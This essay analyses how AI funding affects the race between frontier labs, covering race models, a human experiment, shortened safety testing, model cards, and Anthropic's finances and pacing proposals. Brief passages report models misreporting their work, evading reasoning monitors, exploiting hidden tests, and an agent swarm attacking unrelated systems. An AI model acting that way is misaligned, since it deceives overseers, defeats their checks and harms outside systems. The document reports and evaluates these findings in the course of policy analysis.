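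In this model, the labs' computing doubles every six months regardless of what investors do, but investors could still affect the size of the prize. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing labs use about 8% of their computing for capability research and the risk falls to 49%. If it is three-quarters, they use all the computing not reserved for safety on capability research, and the risk rises to 81%. High valuations for the leading lab could therefore matter a good deal. The discount rate matters less to racing labs. Tripling it from 3% to 9% a year would raise the hazard reduction they demand only from 8.3 to about 9.8 points.

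Labs can't reduce the risk much by spending their own money on caution. If one lab slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Gan's labs choose a research share once and keep it, but the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only if the leading firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow the further above it the firm goes.

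Some invented numbers show how the firms decide. Suppose a firm going at top speed gains one unit of capability a year, while the threshold rises by half a unit. Each unit raises the firm's own profit by about 30% and lowers its rival's by about 20%. If both firms race, each one's profit grows about 5 points a year faster than if both had kept to the threshold. If one firm keeps to the threshold while the other races, it gives up about 15 points of growth a year. If the risk above the threshold is constant, those two numbers separate three cases:

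- If the risk is below 5% a year, both firms race, because they would rather live with it than slow down.
- If the risk is between 5% and 15%, the firms may both race or both keep to the threshold. Each would prefer mutual restraint, but a firm that slows down alone mostly loses ground.
- If the risk is above 15%, permanent racing breaks down, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Both can then keep to the threshold.

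Anthropic's unwillingness to pause alone makes sense in the middle case.

Restraint also depends on where the firms start. Two equally capable firms slightly above the threshold both pause until it rises to their level, then advance along with it. If they are far above it, they keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to let it.

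In this model, abundant capital could raise the firms' top speed. If they could gain two units a year instead of one, the boundaries in the example would move from 5% and 15% to 15% and 45%. A risk of 10% a year, which previously allowed for restraint, would then lead to a race. If the money also doubled the speed of safety progress, the boundaries would be 10% and 30%, still twice their original levels. A boom could also put both firms so far above the threshold that neither wants to stop.

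By contrast, a lower discount rate favours restraint if the risk grows as firms move further above the threshold, because patient firms care more about the high risks that come later in a race.

All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. In practice, developers have internal models that outsiders don't know about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag before a new model is deployed, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can race in secret during the lag and gain a lasting lead before its rival finds out and responds.

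In the example, with a discount rate of 20% a year and a risk of 6%, their formula implies that restraint can be sustained only if the lag is shorter than about eight months. With a risk of 10%, the lag can be as long as four years. Outside evaluators who report on internal models could shorten the lag. Secure funding might lengthen it, since a developer that doesn't need the revenue can keep its best model private for longer. That would leave more time for testing but also make a secret lead easier to build.

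Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In the earlier example with μ and e equal to 1, two teams that know neither team's capability face a 50% risk of disaster, compared with 67% if they know both. The teams in their model choose a safety level once, so information only helps them judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to catch a rival that breaks away. Real developers can change their plans, so transparency seems more likely to help than to hurt, at least where they are willing to slow down together.

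### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race of this kind on people. They recruited 471 participants online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing one other company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount:

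| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front won 100, or the two split it if they were tied. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For example, a winner who chose the unsafe option in six out of nine rounds of the 60% version had a 40% chance of a setback.

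Players often chose unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%, which wasn't necessarily reckless. If two players choose safe in all nine rounds, they split the prize and get 50 each. If one of them instead chooses unsafe just once, that player has a 90% chance of winning the whole 100.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and these failed. Players were about as likely to choose unsafe with a maximum of 60% as with 90%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. A player was much more likely to choose unsafe if the rival had just done so.

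They also found that when both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of that player choosing unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the effect disappeared or even reversed. In a simpler analysis that averaged over all these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

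The experiment's rules may also explain part of the pattern. Only the winner or tied winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had almost no reason to be careful. In the real AI race, a developer that is behind would still suffer from a catastrophe it caused. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless.

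### What abundant capital could change

Capital could affect safety in these models through at least six channels, and some of them work in both directions.

| What capital could change | Likely direction | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | More, if start-ups can raise enough to compete | Usually lower. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four |
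| Gap between rivals | Narrower if followers get the money, wider if the leader does | A narrower gap makes the leader less careful. A wider one may make the follower less careful |
| Cost of computing | Lower | Higher if safety improves quickly with more computing, lower if better performance makes systems much harder to control |
| Patience | Greater, if investors accept low returns or can wait | Higher for a given prize, but patient investors also put more value on a distant prize |
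| Top speed | Higher | Lower, because firms gain more by racing |
| Size of the prize | Larger, if investors reward the leader with a high valuation | Lower |

The effect of a funding boom on safety therefore depends partly on who gets the money. A boom would help safety most if it gave one careful developer a large lead, and harm it most if it kept several developers close in capability. In the first half of 2026, over half of all private AI funding went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models were almost equally capable. That is close to the worst distribution for safety, unless cheap computing improves safety faster than the theoretical models' pessimistic cases assume.

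## What happened to safety testing, 2023–2026

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, with far more money, it gave some testers less than a week to examine a new model. This seems to weaken the case that secure funding makes developers more patient. But better tools can shorten tests without weakening them, and developers now publish much more about their models than they did in 2023.

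### From six months to a few days

Some of the time spent testing GPT-4 was clearly useful. One tester later told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

OpenAI hurried much more with GPT-4o in the spring of 2024. The launch was the first real trial of its Preparedness Framework, a written policy on catastrophic risks. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests had taken nine days and that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before the conference opened.

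The Financial Times reported the steepest cut in April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that the work had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported that testing time had fallen from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the change "reckless". The model was o3, and METR, which tested it before its release that month, also wrote that it had had relatively little time.

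The figures for GPT-4 and o3 don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI spent the six months on GPT-4 both testing and fixing the model, while the few days for o3 in 2025 were the time some testers had. Still, people who had seen both thought the testing had become worse as well as quicker.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made it more efficient. This is plausible for tests that already exist, but less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of yet. If skilled people need two months to discover what a model can do, they will not discover it in a one-week test, however fast the computers are.

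OpenAI was also releasing smaller updates more often, and a model that differs little from the last one needs less new testing. But that explains only part of the fall. OpenAI launched five flagships in 2025, so a week of testing for each would have totaled five weeks, compared with six months for GPT-4 alone.

### Late and missing model cards

Developers describe their tests and the results in a model card, or system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a card until 16 April, and the first version was only six pages long. In 2023 Google had promised the White House to publish such reports for significant new models. It defended the delay by calling the release experimental, although it had opened the model to all users within days.

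xAI released Grok 4 that July with no card at all. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised this as irresponsible. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't check until xAI published a card in August.

Neither case shows how long the developer spent on testing, because a late card can mean that the tests were unfinished or that only the paperwork was. A repeat of the Grok 4 launch would now be illegal in California, where SB 53 has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish a safety report by the day they release a new frontier model. The law sets no minimum testing time, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

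### Longer cards and staged releases

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* is dated 3 September 2026, the day the model launched, and includes tests by two outside groups, the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. System cards have become much longer. The one for GPT-4 had about 60 pages, while Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 has 319, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on Anthropic's plans to go public.

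Developers also include unflattering results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the card OpenAI published that November. OpenAI admitted that its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better, in at least some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

It is now harder to tell how long developers spend on testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), like the one for GPT-6 Astra, is organised by type of danger rather than by date. Evaluators' reports give a better idea of what the evaluators could examine. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had given it both the final GPT-5.6 Sol model and a version without the usual guardrails, along with the model's raw reasoning. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report.

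This was fairly generous access, but METR struggled to measure the model's abilities because the model cheated so often. On one task, it put exploits in its submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The final score depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts, so an extra month wouldn't necessarily have produced a clearer answer.

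Some developers have released models in stages. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI promised the model to a limited set of organisations at first and to paying users over the following days. Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected users for about two weeks. Anthropic held its Mythos model back for longer. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, roughly 200 vetted organisations had access by June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with extra filters.

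The 319 pages on Fable 5 did not settle whether it was safe to release. Three days after the launch, following a report that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. A security expert who reviewed the public account of the bypass thought the model was working as intended.

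Dario Amodei says several safety measures cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, applying strict biological filters and supporting SB 53 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Mowshowitz agrees that they were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A company that only wanted to go faster probably wouldn't have done this, though the incidents also gave both companies a commercial reason to act.

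Evidence on safety staff is patchier. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. That same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. Google pays its team out of profits, which fits the idea that secure funding helps, but two companies in one year are weak evidence.

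### Outside reviews that arrive after the release

Outside reviewers now examine developers' arguments that their models are safe, as well as the models themselves. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published five months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, agreed that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 only about a month after that model came out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies.

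Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, received a more critical review. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

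Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly light review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In November, with much better access, METR looked at whether Anthropic's models were dangerously speeding up AI research. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July.

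Anthropic's report covered its models up to 15 July, and the October review came out more than three months after that date. Anthropic released flagship models about 2.3 months apart in 2026, so a review that takes this long can come out after the next model. It can still influence later releases, but it comes too late to stop the release of the model it examines. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. Assessors who work alongside a developer's staff might be quicker.

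Anthropic's report also described a lapse that pre-release testing wouldn't have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars during those eleven months, so it could have afforded to run the filters.

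### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had included a milder condition in its framework, warning that it might follow the rules only if other developers adopted similar ones.

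Under OpenAI's revised framework, a worrying test result leads to stronger safeguards rather than a cancelled release. GPT-6.2 Astra met the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", and OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. More testing time would therefore improve safety only if OpenAI could design good safeguards against the risks testers found.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter to begin with. In the 2023 version, the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, though it reserved the right to reconsider if other developers didn't do the same. It loosened some of the details over the next two years. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough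 ones. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its standard for protecting models from theft. Opus 4 was the first model the standard applied to.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors didn't. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic similarly argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

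The new policy still contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
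- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a leader gives up the most safety in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Anthropic and OpenAI had almost equally capable models by August 2026, so the first promise would have been hard to invoke.

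The revision had some reasonable defenders. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, largely accepted Anthropic's argument, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard, and it preferred an honest limit to a promise nobody would keep. But it warned that companies which had copied Anthropic's original policy might now back away from their commitments too.

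### What the sources blame

The table lists the main cases in which a developer shortened testing, delayed disclosure or loosened its rules, with the reason staff, reporters or the developer gave.

| Case | Reason given | The developer's finances |
|---|---|---|
| About a week of tests for GPT-4o (May 2024) | A launch date set to beat Google's conference | Five months before OpenAI raised $6.6 billion |
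| Less than a week for some testers of o3 (April 2025) | Competition from rivals; OpenAI credited automation | Weeks after OpenAI announced a $40 billion round |
| Late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (March–April 2025) | Google called the release experimental | Alphabet's profits |
| OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards (April 2025) | Rivals' releases | As for o3 |
| No card for Grok 4 (July 2025) | None | About a week after xAI raised $10 billion in shares and debt |
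| Anthropic's dropped pause commitment (February 2026) | Rivals that wouldn't pause | The month Anthropic raised $30 billion |

Rivals are a stated reason in four of the six cases, and investors in none. This supports the view that developers cut corners to beat each other, but testers may not know why executives chose a launch date. A company also has reason to blame its competitors, because pressure from investors is a much worse excuse for dropping a safety promise. OpenAI may have wanted to upstage Google partly to impress the investors it would soon ask for money.

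Outside commentators do blame financing. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how Anthropic loosened its safety policy as its valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. Over the same period, SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7, yet investors kept paying more. The essay argues that so high a valuation makes sense only if revenue grows enormously by 2030, so a pause would break an implicit promise to shareholders.

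The argument is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Anthropic's valuation rose almost continuously, so almost any policy change would have followed a rise in valuation. Its models were also becoming more capable, which made it more likely that Anthropic would have to keep its promise to pause. It would have had reason to reconsider the promise even if its valuation had stayed at $4 billion.

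The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* makes the related point that listing on the stock market exposes companies to pressure over quarterly earnings. This pressure may matter later, but Anthropic had been listed for only a few weeks by early December 2026, and all the cases in the table came before its listing.

None of the developers in the table seems to have been about to run out of cash, so an immediate threat to survival doesn't explain what they did. OpenAI comes closest, since its investors had promised most of the $40 billion for later in 2025 and tied some of it to a corporate restructuring. The timing of the lapses doesn't show that new money caused them either, because these companies raise money so often that almost anything they do will fall close to a funding round.

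Developers with rich parent companies haven't been reliably more patient. Google could have delayed its release three weeks until the model card was ready without any risk to its finances. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, graded developers on safety. Anthropic (C+) and OpenAI (C), which relied on investors, scored higher than Google DeepMind (C−) and Meta (D), which didn't need outside funding. xAI also got a D. The leaders' attitudes to safety seem to have mattered more than where the money came from.

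The comparison leaves out companies that are actually short of money. Most of the American neolabs have never released a model near the frontier, so there is little evidence of whether they would test such a model longer or rush it out to raise their next round.

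## Whether secure funding could slow the race

If developers hurry because they are under pressure to survive, more money should slow them down. A rich developer can turn away customers it distrusts, pay for long tests and hold back a finished model. Anthropic is an unusually good test of this idea because in 2026 it held more cash than almost any other company and its chief executive said publicly that AI progress should slow.

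### Why a company near failure takes risks

The owners of a nearly bankrupt company may bet on a long shot, because limited liability means they lose nothing more if it fails. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection." The usual example is the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s, many of which were already insolvent when they put insured deposits into risky property.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can release a model now or after six months of testing. If it releases now, it has a 90% chance of earning $10 billion and a 10% chance of earning nothing because the model fails seriously and causes $50 billion of damage. If it tests first, it earns $8 billion and the model doesn't fail.

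A developer with $100 billion in the bank would have to pay for the damage. It expects releasing now to bring in $9 billion and cause $5 billion of damage, for a net gain of $4 billion, so it waits. A developer whose cash runs out in three months can't wait. Its owners also stand to gain the full $9 billion from releasing now, because if the model fails, the company goes bankrupt and other people bear the loss.

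Lending the second developer enough to survive for six months wouldn't change its decision, because going ahead would still be worth $9 billion to its owners, while waiting would be worth $8 billion. They would wait only if a failure would cost them more than $10 billion of their own money. So for funding to make a company careful, it has to give the owners something to lose as well as time.

No developer has enough assets at stake to cover the damage from the worst accidents. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Nolan noted, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a failure caused $5 trillion of damage, a company with $100 billion would have to pay for only 2% of it.

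Companies in financial trouble don't always take bigger risks, either. The economist Joshua Rauh found in 2009 that American companies with weak credit ratings and underfunded pension plans tended to hold safer pension investments than healthier companies did. Managers who fear for their jobs may become cautious even when theory predicts that shareholders would gain from more risk.

### Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI

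Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to avoid this kind of pressure. According to the Chinese report *Ilya新模型要来了* (机器之心, 2026), the company would have one goal and one product, and would "scale in peace" without rushing out updates to beat competitors. It published no research for about two years, and its website had little more than a mission statement and a job application page. In 2025 it reportedly turned down a takeover offer from Meta, which then hired Gross. A start-up running out of money might have had to accept the offer.

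But Safe Superintelligence was still trying to grow quickly. In July 2026 Nvidia bought a substantial stake, and the company said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). By late August it had raised $7 billion in all, and Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that it might soon show its first product. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that the company planned to release a model that month.

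Sutskever had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he might release something before reaching superintelligence, because getting there might take a long time and because there was value in having powerful AI out in the world. Neither reason has much to do with running out of money. The funding apparently let Safe Superintelligence go two years without launching a product, but there is no sign that it slowed the research. The company published so little that outsiders couldn't tell whether it used the time to make its models safer.

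OpenAI shows how needing money can change a developer's structure. In 2019 its non-profit created a company that could take outside investment, and OpenAI explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The company capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors, and the non-profit would receive everything above the cap.

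By December 2024 OpenAI was arguing that it now needed much larger sums, which investors would supply only in exchange for conventional shares. SoftBank led its $40 billion round the following March, on terms that allowed the round to be cut to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI restructured that October and removed the profit cap. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the directors, a power OpenAI had at one stage planned to take away.

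OpenAI was in no position to refuse. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is an operating loss of about $57 million a day. So OpenAI's need for capital did weaken a rule its founders had designed to limit the profit motive. But it needed so much capital because it was trying to stay at the frontier, so the shortage of money was partly a result of the race.

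### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but didn't release it to the public. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to be more conservative than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported. If the survival-pressure argument is right, this caution is what we would expect from a rich company.

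Less than two months later, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Google was as rich as before, but it now had a rival that might take its search users. In the earlier example, suppose the tested model would earn only $3 billion because rivals win customers during the six months of testing. The rich developer then does better by releasing now, for an expected $4 billion, even though it has enough cash to wait.

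Meta fits the same pattern. Its funding was easily secure enough for Mark Zuckerberg to wait until superintelligence looked more certain, but he preferred to risk misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars.

### How long Anthropic could afford to wait

Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz's higher figure may also include longer-term investments. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

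Anthropic had spent so little of the money because its business was roughly covering its own costs. Tully found that operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, while capital expenditures were only $482 million.

The stock-market listing then added about $79.4 billion before fees, from Anthropic's sale of about 956 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the total raised at $81.3 billion, but that includes about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders, who sold the rest of the 980 million shares. Even by Tully's lower figure, the company should have ended November with around $200 billion.

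By a rough calculation, Anthropic's cash would last about three years if it stopped improving its models and its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, about $67 billion a year. It owes about $71 billion for computing and equipment in the first year. If everything else costs $30 billion, it would lose $34 billion that year, or about a sixth of its cash, and its computing bills rise after that. If revenue halved immediately because customers left for better models, the cash would last a little over two years.

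Anthropic could therefore slow down for a year without risking bankruptcy. If it doesn't, the reason must be something other than survival.

Anthropic used this freedom in February 2026, when it refused to let the US military, a customer, use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic said in court that this could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The company raised $30 billion the same month, which must have made the loss easier to bear, and the dispute may also have attracted customers who admired the refusal.

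That same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training even if its competitors kept going. It was willing to give up revenue, but it would not promise to let rivals overtake it.

### What Anthropic does alone

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. It proposed that leading developers slow down or pause to give safety research time to catch up. As Fudan University explains, the proposal depended on well-resourced labs in several countries stopping under the same conditions, with some way to verify that they had. In practice, both the United States and China would have to take part. Anthropic argued against pausing alone for much the same reasons as in its revised Responsible Scaling Policy.

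Verifying a pause would be difficult because a company can train a model in a private data centre without outsiders noticing. Anthropic acknowledged that this would be harder than verifying nuclear arms control. The company released Claude Fable 5 five days after the report came out.

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

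He also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He argued that researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behaviour from the models of 2023 because they were too weak, but that current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn a lot from studying them for another year or two.

His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, including to the training process. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination might be illegal. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

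In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards this framework and hoped to formalise them. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

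| Measure | Who has to act | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic alone | Work has begun |
| First steps towards the five-part framework | Anthropic alone | Under way but not yet formal |
| Stopping if safe AI proves impossible | Anthropic alone | A promise that depends on Anthropic's own judgement |
| Common standards and limits on pace | Other developers, with government help | Proposed |
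| A deal with authoritarian governments | Governments | Proposed |
| A pause | Leading labs in several countries, with verification | Proposed in June; Amodei called a pause infeasible in November |

The embedded evaluators are a real concession, since they may find things that embarrass Anthropic or delay a release. But their job is to check and report, and a developer can employ them without slowing down. Most of the measures that would directly slow Anthropic depend on other people. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic won't pace the frontier on its own.

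Amodei is fairly open about the reason, writing that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He asks for limits that also bind his rivals, whereas a company worried about money would ask for funding or lower computing bills. He even wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, although Mowshowitz takes self-improvement to be Anthropic's core business plan. These requests make sense if Anthropic cares more about its position relative to OpenAI than about how fast either company moves.

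The September essay was better received than the June proposal. According to TheWrap, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the call to slow down, although Altman had previously called Anthropic's approach to policy "fear-based marketing". In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement between competing labs. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also encouraged steps like embedded evaluators across the industry.

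Agreeing in principle is easy for a company, though. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training in September, but in November they released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index. The companies might have gone even faster without the slowdown, but its effect isn't visible in their releases.

### Whether shareholders would accept a slowdown

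The listing gave Anthropic more cash, but the company now also has to consider its share price. Investors valued it at $1.5 trillion at $83 a share (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). That is about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so shareholders are counting on growth that a pause would delay.

If every developer agreed to a one-year pause, and its only effect was to delay all of Anthropic's future profits by a year, the company would be worth about 9% less to investors who require a 10% return. That loss, roughly $136 billion, is more than all the cash Tully found in the prospectus. A pause that only Anthropic observed would cost shareholders more, because some of the profits would go to rivals permanently. Shareholders can therefore have strong reasons to oppose a slowdown that the company could easily survive.

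In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) expects pressure from these investors to clash with Anthropic's safety commitments. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

However, shareholders can't easily overrule the founders, because the founders hold most of the general votes. The founders have also promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which should weaken their personal interest in a high share price, although a higher price would give them more to donate.

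The company's legal form helps too. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Musk's bid for Twitter. Twitter's directors had a duty to accept a price far above what their advisers thought the company was worth, even if they distrusted the buyer. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

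But this status allows restraint without requiring it. The company has wide freedom to decide what counts as a public benefit, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. OpenAI has the same legal status. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

Founder control therefore weakens the objection about shareholders but strengthens the one about relative position, since founders with the votes and the cash to stop are presumably racing by choice. In his November essay, Amodei says one reason to stay near the front is that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

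### Whether a slowdown would serve the leader

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using talk of danger to get government protection from cheaper open models. The timing of the June proposal added to the suspicion. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation above OpenAI's and had filed confidentially for its listing three days earlier. A pause at that point would have preserved its position and made it harder for new companies to catch up.

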